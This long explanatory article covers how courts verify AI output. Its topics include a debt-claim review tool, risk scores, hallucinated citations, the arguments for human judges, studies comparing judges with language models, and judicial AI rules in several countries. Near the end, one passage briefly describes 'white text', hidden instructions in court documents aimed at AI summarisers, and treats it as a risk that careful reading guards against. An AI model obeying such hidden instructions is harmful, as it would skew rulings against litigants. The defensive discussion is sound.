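# Human verification of algorithmic court decisions: the requirement and its practical limits

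## What it means for a person to verify a court decision made with AI

Courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort incoming cases, summarise files, search for law, predict how defendants will behave and draft rulings. Nearly all of them require a person, usually the judge, to check the AI's output and take responsibility for the result. Verifying an output means checking it against something independent of the system that produced it, such as a statute, a reported case or a document in the case file. A judge who only reads a machine-written draft carefully and finds it sensible has not verified it.

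The condition now covers much judicial work. Motta's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2026) reports, from National Council of Justice (CNJ) data, that Brazilian judges' use of AI has risen sharply. Only 5.5% of judges there systematically disclose when they have used it. The CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) lists 157 AI projects in Brazilian courts, 128 of which began in 2024 or 2025. In the United States, more than 60% of the federal judges who answered a survey had used an AI tool in judicial work, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), though LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) puts daily users at 5.4%.

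### One debt claim, from filing to judgment

Companies that buy unpaid credit-card accounts sometimes sue the cardholders. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 such lawsuits at the Los Angeles County Superior Court. The files average about 55 pages and contain a complaint, a request for judgment and often one or more sworn declarations with business records attached, some of them scanned images. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases. If a cardholder does not respond, the company can ask the court to rule in its favor for that reason, which is called a default judgment.

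Because nobody is arguing the other side, court staff have to look for the defects themselves. The study covers seven legal requirements. The company may not ask for more than it did in its complaint. It must produce a contract or card statement, and a declaration under penalty of perjury from someone with personal knowledge of the records. It must also state, with evidence, the balance when the lender wrote off the debt, the date of the last payment, the debtor's last known address and the chain of companies that have owned the debt. The last payment must fall within four years of the filing.

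Software can enter this process at almost every step. The court's filing system labels each case by type. Two of the 200 cases the researchers first drew had the wrong label, so a reviewer who relied on the label could have applied the wrong checklist. A large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can write, summarise and answer questions, can condense the 55 pages or build a chronology from them. Judges in England and Wales have piloted both uses, according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). Software can also do legal research. Sarah Smith, a circuit judge in Illinois, uses a commercial research tool to find law, organise complex cases and look for weak points in rulings, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*.

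The Default Assistant, a tool built by Worledge and colleagues, then recommends whether each requirement is satisfied. It converts the file to text and, for each requirement, retrieves the few pages most likely to matter. A language model copies out the relevant quotes and tables, and the program discards any it cannot find in the original file. The model then writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining passages. A member of staff decides whether to accept the recommendation.

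A risk score is a number computed from data about a defendant that predicts reoffending or failure to appear in court. Risk scores are used in criminal cases, at bail, sentencing and parole, and do not naturally fit debt claims. The Default Assistant also produces the closest equivalent there, a flag on files that are more likely than others to contain errors.

A language model could draft a judgment, and in principle software could issue it, but courts do not go that far. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe treat the output of generative AI as never binding, and a judge signs the judgment. By then, a clerk (any legally trained assistant who researches or drafts for a judge) has often done much of the checking. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge, moved to a civil court assuming he would need AI for its huge and repetitive caseload. He told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive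 transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he was not delegating blindly and had always pressed his team to check everything.

### What a person can check in three kinds of system

How much "everything" can include depends on the software. For the four-year time limit, for example, one complaint that Worledge and colleagues reproduce gives the date of last payment as 4 December 2022.

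A fixed-rule program would add four years to 4 December 2022 and compare the result with the filing date. Anyone who reads code can check whether the rule matches the statute, and anyone can rerun the program and get the same answer. But the code does not show whether 4 December 2022 is the right date. If a card statement at the back of the file showed that the last payment was in 2019, a complaint filed in 2024 would be too late, yet the program would still accept it as on time.

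The inputs and formula behind a statistical risk score may or may not be visible. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial, combines nine factors. In *Man and Machine*, their review of research on such tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that its weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. A clerk who has the weights and the defendant's record can redo the sum on paper. COMPAS, a commercial product, is harder to check because its maker publishes little about how it works. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum, but a defence lawyer can't recompute a client's score from that approximation.

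Recalculating a risk score, even perfectly, verifies only the arithmetic. A 65% chance of reoffending describes people with similar records, so what this defendant later does cannot show that the figure was wrong. The formula also cannot determine where "high risk" should begin. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call setting that threshold a normative choice, so a judge may disagree with whoever made it.

A judge can't check a large language model's answer against a readable rule or follow the computation that produced it. Running the model again doesn't verify the answer either. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, said in an April 2026 speech that such systems "will not answer the same question in the same way every time" (quoted in Tumbridge and Peake's commentary on the speech). A different answer therefore doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong, and an identical answer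 may repeat the same mistake.

In January 2025, a South African judge used ChatGPT to check a doubtful citation in *Mavundla v MEC*, where lawyers had cited nine cases, of which only two existed. ChatGPT replied that the case was real and relevant, but both statements were false, according to ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*. No court library could supply the case. Invented or false statements by a language model are usually called hallucinations. In a later South African case, another judge, Ingrid Opperman, distinguished between AI as an assistant and AI as a "verifier of last instance".

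A person can check the text a language model produces. When the model cites a case or quotes a document, a reviewer can check whether that case or document exists. Designers can also hand part of this job to fixed rules, as the Default Assistant does when it searches the file for each quote. The search gives a reviewer good reason to trust that the quoted words are in the file, but it doesn't establish whether they are the words that matter or whether another page contradicts them.

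### Explanation, oversight and appeal

An explanation is an account of why a system gave its output. It can persuade without being true, yet people often treat it as a check. Earlier experiments reviewed by Worledge and colleagues found that free-form explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, while explanations that let people check the evidence can make them less likely to. Other research found that the reasons a language model gives need not match the process that produced its answer. This is why the Default Assistant attaches a quote and a page number to each recommendation. For example, a person can verify the explanation "The plaintiff alleges a last payment in December 2022" against page 2 of the complaint, which is open on the screen.

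Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it. Over-reliance is narrower and easier to measure. It occurs when a reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation on a point they would have got right alone.

Human oversight is the wider duty to supervise an AI system, including the power to ignore, correct or stop it. Verification is one part of oversight, but either can exist without the other. According to Legal Cheek, a central steering group in England and Wales is to oversee which tools the judiciary develops, pilots and deploys. The group could do this well without reading any case files. Similarly, a judge with full authority to reject a draft may approve it without reading it. Verification can also happen without the power to act on it, as when a clerk finds an error but cannot stop the judgment.

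An appeal comes after the judgment and depends on one of the parties, usually the losing side, to request it. The higher court may never learn that software wrote the disputed paragraph.

In 2023, Birss used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. He said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one, so his own knowledge gave him an independent standard for checking the output. For a short passage in a field he had mastered, that is probably as good as verification gets. But the tool saves a judge the least work in such cases. It saves more when the judge has not read all the documents or does not know the law, and the judge then needs a different standard to check the output against.

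### Five things to verify

An AI-assisted decision has four parts that a reviewer can check in the individual case. The fifth item below needs many cases.

1. **The input data.** These are the facts that went into the system: the date of last payment, the defendant's age and record, the text that software extracted from a scanned page. The check is a comparison with the original document. An error here passes through a perfectly good program untouched.
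2. **The cited law.** For proceedings before a UK immigration tribunal, Tumbridge and Peake report, the claim form now has lawyers confirm that each authority they cite exists, that the citation leads to it, and that it supports the point. A judge checking a draft needs the same steps. A database search settles whether the case exists, but someone has to read it to know whether it helps. A real case can also be the wrong one: the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns that language models often lean heavily on American and historic law.
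3. **The use of the case file.** Checking a quote against its page is quick. Omissions are much harder, because the draft gives the reviewer nothing to click on. Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology analyst whom ITWeb interviewed, sees real value in AI that reconciles evidence, provided the judge looks for what it left out and what it assumed along the way.
4. **The reasoning from law and facts to the result.** Every quote can be genuine and every case real, and the conclusion may still not follow. A complaint that states a date of last payment has made an allegation; the California rule also demands evidence of the date in a sworn declaration, and a draft that treats the one as the other is wrong although each of its citations is accurate. Judge Smith keeps this step for herself, along with finding the facts.
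5. **The system's general reliability.** No single file reveals how often a tool is wrong. Someone has to run it on many cases and compare the results with answers established separately. Worledge and colleagues had at least three trained law students label each case and took the majority view as correct. Even so, before that vote, the annotators agreed only 88% of the time on the last-payment requirement, so the yardstick itself has some give in it. For risk scores, researchers often report a figure called AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools.

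A judge reviewing a single case can check the first four items, given enough time. A court administration or outside researchers must check the fifth, and the judge has to trust their findings.

### What "final safeguard" means

The judge's check comes late in a sequence of controls that begins with testing. The English pilots tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking each needed. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, argues that American judges face an unsatisfactory choice of tools and should have a secure testing environment that the judiciary controls.

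The court then decides which tools to buy or approve. English judges may use only approved tools, with data held in the UK and web access switched off. Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* covers a New York policy that sets out which types of model court staff may use. Courts also limit what AI may be used for. The NCSC's *Principles and Practices for AI in State Courts* (2025), written for American state courts, require meaningful human review wherever AI predicts reoffending, and rule out automated decisions on incarceration, family relations or housing. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from October 2026, confines AI to supporting judges' decisions.

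Training comes next, and Sawicki (2026) reported in *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* that it remains scattershot in the United States. A person then checks the output, and the only check after that is an appeal.

By the time a judge spots an invented case in a draft, the earlier controls have failed to prevent it. Testing missed the flaw, or revealed it and the court approved the tool anyway. The limits on use allowed a language model to supply legal authorities. If a clerk prepared the draft, the clerk's training did not stop the citation from reaching the judge. With language models, the court has usually accepted the flaw knowingly, since the English guidance for judges describes wrong answers as "not infrequent". People therefore have to check a language model's output every day for errors that everyone involved earlier knew would occur, although the word "safeguard" suggests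 protection against unusual failures.

How much protection human review gives depends on how often the tool makes errors and what share of them reviewers find. Suppose a tool puts one error into each of 10 drafts in every 100, and reviewers find 7 of the 10. The detection rate is 70%, and the residual error is the three faulty decisions that are still issued. A tool that made only 5 errors per 100 drafts would reduce the residual error to 1.5 if reviewers kept checking as carefully as before, but they may not once errors become rare.

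Appeal courts can correct those remaining errors only if someone appeals. In the Los Angeles debt cases, the person with a reason to appeal is by definition someone who did not respond to the claim.

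## Why the last check is given to a human judge

Courts and legal scholars give five reasons for having a judge check AI output. Four are that the law gives judicial power to people, the parties need someone to consider their case, someone must answer for the result, and the loser must be able to challenge it. These four concern legitimacy, meaning whether the court had the right to decide in the way it did, and would apply even to a program that never made a mistake. The fifth reason, that a person catches errors the machine misses, is an empirical claim and could turn out to be false. If it were the only reason, a court could drop the check once its software made fewer errors than the judges reviewing it.

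### A power that belongs to a person

The argument from authority is that a constitution or statute gives judicial power to appointed people, who may not delegate it. A judge must therefore make the decision, even if software contributed to it.

In South Africa both premises rest on the constitution's text. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the constitution allows the appointment of any "appropriately qualified woman or man" and requires that person to take an oath. In July 2026 Judge Opperman remarked in *FJL v TGO* that leaving a decision to a robot would breach the oath, though the remark does not bind later courts.

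Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, traces similar rules to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing any decision appraising human conduct on automatic processing that describes a person's profile or personality. For the United States, Huq reasons from the right to a jury. If a judge may not take the jurors' place in a criminal trial, presumably a machine may not either.

This argument is strong under current law, but legislatures can change the law. Even Eugene Volokh, a law professor who defends AI judges in principle, expects that the federal and state constitutions would have to change first. The argument also doesn't establish how carefully a judge must check. Judges have long signed text that their clerks drafted, and a judge who signs a machine's draft without reading it has formally exercised the power in person but has not verified the decision.

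### Someone who considers the case

A second argument is based on the right to a fair hearing. A party has had a hearing only if whoever decides the case considered what that party put forward. Software processes submissions without considering them, so a person must consider them.

South African law supports the first premise. In *Vodacom v Makate* (2025), the Constitutional Court described the "duty of proper consideration" as part of the right to a fair hearing. But as Webber Wentzel note, the case concerned a court that had failed to consider material at all. That court consisted of human judges, so putting a person in charge does not guarantee that anyone considers the arguments.

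The second premise is more controversial. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes judging a program by the quality of its written opinions, regardless of how it reaches its decisions. In his test, a program and, say, ten average judges would each write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts would rate them without knowing which ones the program wrote. If the program did at least as well as the average judge, it would be good enough to replace one. A program meant for the Supreme Court would have to match the usual candidates for that court, who are mostly experienced appeal judges.

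Volokh's standard for the contest is persuasion. He argues that a program that can write a convincing brief for either side can also write both, compare them and adopt the stronger one. He would have such programs start by drafting opinions for judges. If judges kept adopting the drafts, the courts could let the programs decide cases.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, rejects AI judges even if they work. A system might accurately predict how a good judge would rule, but it would do so from correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Anyone who thinks a hearing requires consideration would not accept a correct prediction as a substitute. Volokh, by contrast, thinks the parties seek the correct answer and good reasons. No experiment can settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept every result about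 accuracy.

Persuasion has a more practical weakness as a standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how several language models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The examiners found that the most advanced models, notably GPT-4.1, wrote texts that non-experts could mistake for professional judgments. Across all the models, legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. The examiners were not misled, which supports Volokh's choice of an expert panel, and newer models reason much better. Still, an expert who reads only the opinion can't tell whether it left out a document. Volokh proposes a different test for findings of fact.

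Huq questions the fair-hearing argument for a different reason. He doubts that people have a strong enough interest in personal participation to create a right to a human decision. In American criminal trials, most defendants take part through a lawyer, and the constitution mainly protects their choice of who speaks for them. He doesn't think "dignity" settles the matter either, since a survey of US Supreme Court opinions found the justices using the word in five different senses.

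Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one from a tool that does not rely on flawed data or violate due process, privacy or equality. He has in mind high-volume predictions with plenty of past data, such as those used for bail or welfare. He excludes decisions with a moral component, which include many of the questions that courts now settle at trial. His article is therefore a serious challenge to requiring human decisions on bail, but a weak one in custody disputes, for example.

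If the fair-hearing argument is right, verification alone is not enough. A judge could check every quote and citation in a draft, find them all accurate, and never consider the losing party's best point because the draft omitted it. The party would probably never find out. Webber Wentzel explain that South African judges deliberate in confidence and that the law presumes they keep their oath, so a litigant who suspects that a machine decided the case has almost no way to prove it.

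### Someone to answer for the result

Courts can take away people's money, liberty and children, and someone must be answerable when they do so wrongly. Software can't be disciplined or removed from office, so a judge must accept responsibility for the ruling. According to Legal Cheek, Birss said he was taking "full personal responsibility" for the judgment he had partly written with ChatGPT. Under the English judiciary's position statement of October 2026, the judge likewise remains "fully accountable".

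Birss already knew the law that ChatGPT summarised for him. A judge who does not know it, or who has no time to open the file, is equally responsible for the ruling but has much less control over it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's 2019 article on accidents with automated systems, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system. In a court, the judge could absorb blame that belongs partly to the supplier or the administrators who bought the tool.

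Elish's objection adds a condition to the argument for accountability without refuting it. Naming a judge as responsible is fair only if that judge has the time, documents and authority to stop a bad ruling. Even then, it would be odd if the people who chose the tool bore no responsibility.

### The right to challenge

The fourth argument is that a court can get the facts wrong or apply the wrong rule, so the people bound by its decision must be able to put their objections to someone who can change it. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions in general. They model it on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure, and want it alongside regulation of the systems themselves.

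A flawless machine would never misapply a rule, but people would still have reason to challenge its decisions. As Huq observes, someone may want an exception from a rule that normally covers their case. They might also ask a higher court to change the rule. And without challenges, it would be hard to establish that the machine was flawless.

This argument does not show that a person must check the decision before the court issues it. A machine could decide first, provided that a human judge heard any challenge. However, that arrangement would protect only people who object, not those who never respond.

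### Catching errors

Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Defenders of human review usually have cases like this in mind. Machines make errors, and reviewers find some of them, which makes decisions more accurate.

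The conclusion also requires that reviewers remove more errors than they introduce, though its defenders rarely say so. On some tasks this is doubtful. Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, whom Huq cites, studied arraignments for domestic violence, the early hearings at which a court decides whether to release a defendant. They estimated that relying on machine forecasts instead of judges could cut repeat offending among those released from 20% to 10%. If judges freely overruled such forecasts, they might bring back many of the errors the tool had avoided. Huq suggests that frequent audits may protect people better than individual review.

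Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies that call for it and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Yet the promise of oversight makes a flawed tool easier to adopt, because officials can answer complaints about its accuracy by pointing to the person who will check it. They then pay less attention to whether the tool should be used at all. Green wants agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it suits the job and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit their case to public review.

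Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. According to official guidance that Huq discusses, this rule does not apply if a reviewer meaningfully considers the output. But the regulation does not explain how to judge the quality of the review, a gap that Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* also criticises. Organisations therefore have a reason to add a reviewer but little reason to check whether the reviewer catches errors.

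Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that this right has neither ensured accurate decisions nor protected dignity. He wants the law to strengthen people's agency by other means as well. Green's objection is narrower, and a court could answer it by measuring its reviewers' performance. The English pilots took a step towards this by testing how much human checking each tool needed.

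### Judges and language models on the same cases

Arguments about human review often assume that the judge is more reliable than the algorithm. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested this assumption by giving language models cases that researchers had previously given to American federal judges.

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which 31 judges decided a war crimes defendant's appeal before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment varied the precedent and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the convictions of the two defendants differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written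 reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, put the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic portrayal, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried to make it behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to take sympathy into account. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

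For their second study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). In that experiment, 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied in a dispute about a car accident.

- **The court's own law.** Some judges sat in an imaginary case in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule: apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard and asks which state has the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers took the correct answer there to be the state where both parties lived.
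- **The accident.** It took place in either Kansas or Nebraska.
- **Sympathy.** The materials favoured either the injured person or the defendant.

These choices produce eight versions of the case. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that the judges reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time and GPT-5 did so every time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50% each. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges.

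The judges' 48% error rate counts every departure from the law as the researchers read it, and some of those departures may not have been mistakes. South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, so some judges may have chosen the other state's law because they thought the result fairer. That explanation works less well for Wyoming, where the rule leaves little discretion. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* reports that judges still made mistakes there. They followed the law only slightly more often than in South Dakota, and the difference was not statistically significant.

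The test was also narrow, because every participant received the relevant materials for one legal question with an agreed answer. The study shows that the best models can reason from given law and facts to a result on such a question more reliably than federal judges can. It did not test whether a model would notice that a document was missing from a long file or that a witness was lying.

Posner still wants human judges. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he compared the models to law students, who also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. He argued that judges belong to a complex structure of courts and political pressures that software could not easily replace. He also objected that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what drove its decision.

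The last objection applies to people too. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' reasons left out the factor that seems to have influenced them. Other research, summarised by Wills, has found that the order of evidence can affect how legal professionals, including judges, assess criminal cases. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that such flaws do not justify handing decisions to machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. That may be a reason to value human judgment, but it does not make human judges more accurate.

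### What a less accurate checker can add

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10 of every 100 drafts are faulty and the judge corrects 7 of them. The judge will sometimes also change a draft that was right and make it wrong. If this happens to 7 of the other 90 drafts, there are still 10 errors after the review.

More generally, let *a* be the share of drafts that are correct before review, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct drafts that the judge wrongly changes. If the judge fixes every error they find, review reduces the number of errors only when

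*d* × (1 − *a*) > *f* × *a*

If a judge catches 70% of the errors made by a model that is right 90% of the time, the review reduces the total number of errors only if the judge spoils less than about 8% of the correct drafts. If the model is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.7%. As models improve, a judge who overrules them on instinct becomes more likely to do harm.

Posner and Saran's choice-of-law experiment compared judges and models as decision-makers, so it does not measure how well judges would check a model's answers. If judges had decided each case afresh and substituted their own answers for GPT-5's, accuracy would have fallen from 100% to 52%, but they would not have been verifying its answers. People can often confirm an answer they would not have reached alone. To verify GPT-5's answer in a Wyoming case, for example, a judge needs to look up Wyoming's rule and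 find out where the accident happened.

A judge who is less accurate than the model can still improve its work by comparing it with the sources and changing only what those sources contradict. The judge can also catch a factual error that entered the system before the model began to reason.

Posner and Saran see another role for the judge, which is to depart from a strict rule when it would lead to a bad decision. They call this apparent weakness of human judges a strength. A judge who does this is exercising discretion rather than checking the model's answer. The war crimes experiment shows the danger, since the judges seem to have favoured one defendant without saying so. If discretion is a reason for keeping a human judge, the judge should state when and why they depart from the rule, because otherwise the losing party cannot challenge the departure.

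In some cases, the law gives no clear answer. "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," Posner said in his lecture. Neither result would be an error, so accuracy is not his reason for preferring a human.

### Whether people will accept a machine's ruling

Senior lawyers disagree about how long the public will share Posner's preference. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who until recently was Master of the Rolls, England's second most senior judge, expects people to eventually accept decisions made by AI, according to Legal Cheek. In a speech in Scotland in 2023, he suggested starting with very minor decisions. The parties would know that a machine had decided and could always appeal to a human judge. He doubted that people would ever accept machine decisions on intensely personal matters such as the welfare of children.

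Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, thinks people will accept an adverse decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine. In a *Daily Telegraph* article quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he also argues that judging depends on "impression as well as moral and emotional response". He therefore wants judges to check AI material for nuance, context and moral sensitivity as well as accuracy. For the first three, judges have no source to look up and must rely on their own sense of the case, which they can form only by knowing it well.

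Vos and Sumption are partly making rival predictions, and an episode in Flint, Michigan, supports Sumption's. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes and went back to human decisions. Huq notes that the city then found far fewer defective pipes. But attitudes can change, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may eventually demand that AI make government decisions.

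Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, treats access to a human judge as part of the right to a fair trial, whatever public opinion may be, in her 2025 report to the General Assembly. She is also concerned about judicial independence, since whoever designs or controls a court's AI could gain influence over the court's rulings. Neither a more accurate model nor greater public trust would remove that danger. A judge's check might, but only if the judge can look beyond the information the system presents.

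For now, the English courts have not adopted Vos's idea of letting machines decide first. Under the position statement issued by Birss, his successor, AI "must not determine the outcome of a case", and the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

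## What the rules require of judges and court staff

Other courts and international bodies have written rules like the English one, and nearly all of these rules call for someone to check AI output before a court relies on it. The rules differ in legal force, in who must check the output and in how much of it they must check, and few describe what the check involves.

### Which rules bind a court

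The EU AI Act is binding law in every member state, but its duties for high-risk AI systems used in courts do not apply yet. A 2026 amending regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In Brazil, the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) already sets rules for how courts develop, audit and use AI.

The English texts are the judiciary's own policy, not legislation. The October 2025 guidance is for individual judges and their staff. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary wrote the October 2026 position statement for the senior judges who work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI. The position statement contains the stricter rule, quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), that the responsible judge must verify every output, so a judge who reads only the guidance will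 find only a duty to check accuracy.

American federal courts have interim guidance on AI, which a task force distributed in July 2025, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that the guidance "recommends" that users review and independently verify all AI-generated content.

The international texts are also guidance. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, adopted an ethical charter in 2018 that includes the principle that AI should stay "under user control". CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) build on that charter. Courts need not follow either document, but both draw on the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the Council's members. UNESCO's guidelines, launched in December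 2025, contain 15 principles, emphasise human oversight and auditability, and are meant as a benchmark for national rules, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025).

India has the most detailed text on verification, but it is still a draft. The Supreme Court of India published its *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) on 3 June and later extended the deadline for public comments to 15 July (*Extension of time for submission of views/comments*, 2026). On 24 November, the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft. The final version won't apply everywhere at once, because the Chief Justice of India will set the starting date for the Supreme Court, and each High Court's chief justice will set it for that court and those below it (The Indian Express, *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI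 use in courts*, 2026). For now, the High Courts of Kerala and Gujarat have guidelines for their district courts (Bakshi, *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*, 2026).

### Who has to check

The English position statement makes the judge responsible for all verification of AI material. The guidance also covers clerks and other support staff, and says judges should discuss with these staff how they use AI and what they are doing to limit the risks. But that discussion does not verify a clerk's memo. Read literally, the position statement requires the judge to recheck any AI material the clerk has already checked.

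Brazil also requires the judge to do the checking. Its rules allow generative AI to draft rulings, but the judge must give each draft "interpretation, verification and review" and remains fully responsible for it, according to Itabira Online, a local news site.

A rule that makes the judge responsible for verification doesn't ensure that a draft reaches the judge. In October 2025, two American federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Xavier Neals in New Jersey, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders that misidentified people and misquoted state law. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports the judges' explanation that the drafts had not gone through their chambers' usual review. Both chambers had a check, but an order could go out without it. A system that blocked orders until someone had recorded a check might have helped, whereas a more strongly worded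 duty to verify probably would not have.

The Indian draft assigns part of the verification to a "Designated Officer", a judge or court official whom the court nominates to supervise a particular tool, verify its output and take responsibility for its use. The officer must review every automated transcript and certify that it is accurate. Someone must also check each machine translation against the original. This is more realistic than leaving everything to the judge, who may not read the language of the original. But the judge then relies on the officer's check without knowing directly how good it was.

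### How much of the output needs checking

The English rule covers "every AI output used in judicial work". Read literally, that includes transcripts, chronologies and meeting summaries. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary notes in the guidance that AI already completes the questions people type into search engines, and presumably nobody expects a judge to verify those suggestions. The rule must have a limit, but its wording does not define one.

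Most other texts vary the duty with the level of risk. The Brazilian resolution calls for effective human supervision and lets courts adjust it to the system's degree of automation and impact. One clause exempts auxiliary tools for procedural services and "decision support" from the principle that people supervise every stage. That exemption is hard to reconcile with the rule on drafts, since a draft ruling is one of the strongest forms of decision support.

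CEPEJ's recommendations on AI vary with the subject matter of the case. It proposes starting with pilots in procedures such as payment orders and small fixed claims, where all the evidence is in documents. In cases about children, fundamental rights or detention, it would limit generative AI to technical support. It asks for "comprehensive human review" wherever a decision could take away someone's liberty.

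The Indian draft requires officers to take "reasonable care" to verify an output before using it, with two exceptions. The responsible officer may skip verification by recording the reasons in writing. A tool used only for administrative work also needs no case-by-case check once the court's AI Secretariat, which supports its committee of judges on AI, has certified it as reliable. The draft does not specify how reliable the tool must be.

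The draft's administrative exemption is wider than it looks because it covers case registration and "defect scrutiny", the search for faults in new filings. An error at that stage can affect the judgment even when nobody thinks of the tool as part of the decision, as the mislabelled files in the Los Angeles debt cases showed.

Still, a graded duty to verify makes more sense than a uniform one. If a court tells its judges to verify everything with equal care, they will decide for themselves what to check first when time runs short.

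### When, and against what

The texts that specify when the check must happen tie it to a stage of the work. English judges must check information before they use or rely on it. CEPEJ asks judges to review outputs thoroughly before "incorporating them into judicial acts or decisions", which can come later. A judge who reads an AI summary before turning to the file may already be relying on it to decide which pages matter, even if none of its wording appears in the judgment. The English rule covers that use, while CEPEJ's general rule arguably does not, but the CEPEJ guidelines separately require judges to verify that a summary faithfully matches the original.

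English guidance is clearest about what judges should check AI output against. They should check law against a maintained, authoritative legal source, and for facts they "must always read the underlying documents". The guidance recommends AI for recalling material the judge would recognise as correct, and advises against using it to find new information the judge cannot verify independently. The judge in *Mavundla* who asked ChatGPT whether a citation was real would not have met this standard, because the chatbot's answer also needed to be verified.

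The duty to read the documents is also the most demanding one in any of these texts. It protects against omissions, which checking the quotes in a draft would not reveal. It also helps against "white text", which is instructions hidden in a document so that a computer reads them but a person does not. A judge who has read the visible document may notice that the summary oddly favours one side. But the guidance also lists summarising long texts among the useful tasks for AI. A judge who uses an AI summary and still reads the documents gains a guide to the file but saves little reading.

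CEPEJ recommends tools that validate legal citations automatically, use only certified official sources and raise an alert when they cannot match a passage to an authoritative database. These tools would catch invented cases fairly well, but not real cases that fail to support the point they are cited for.

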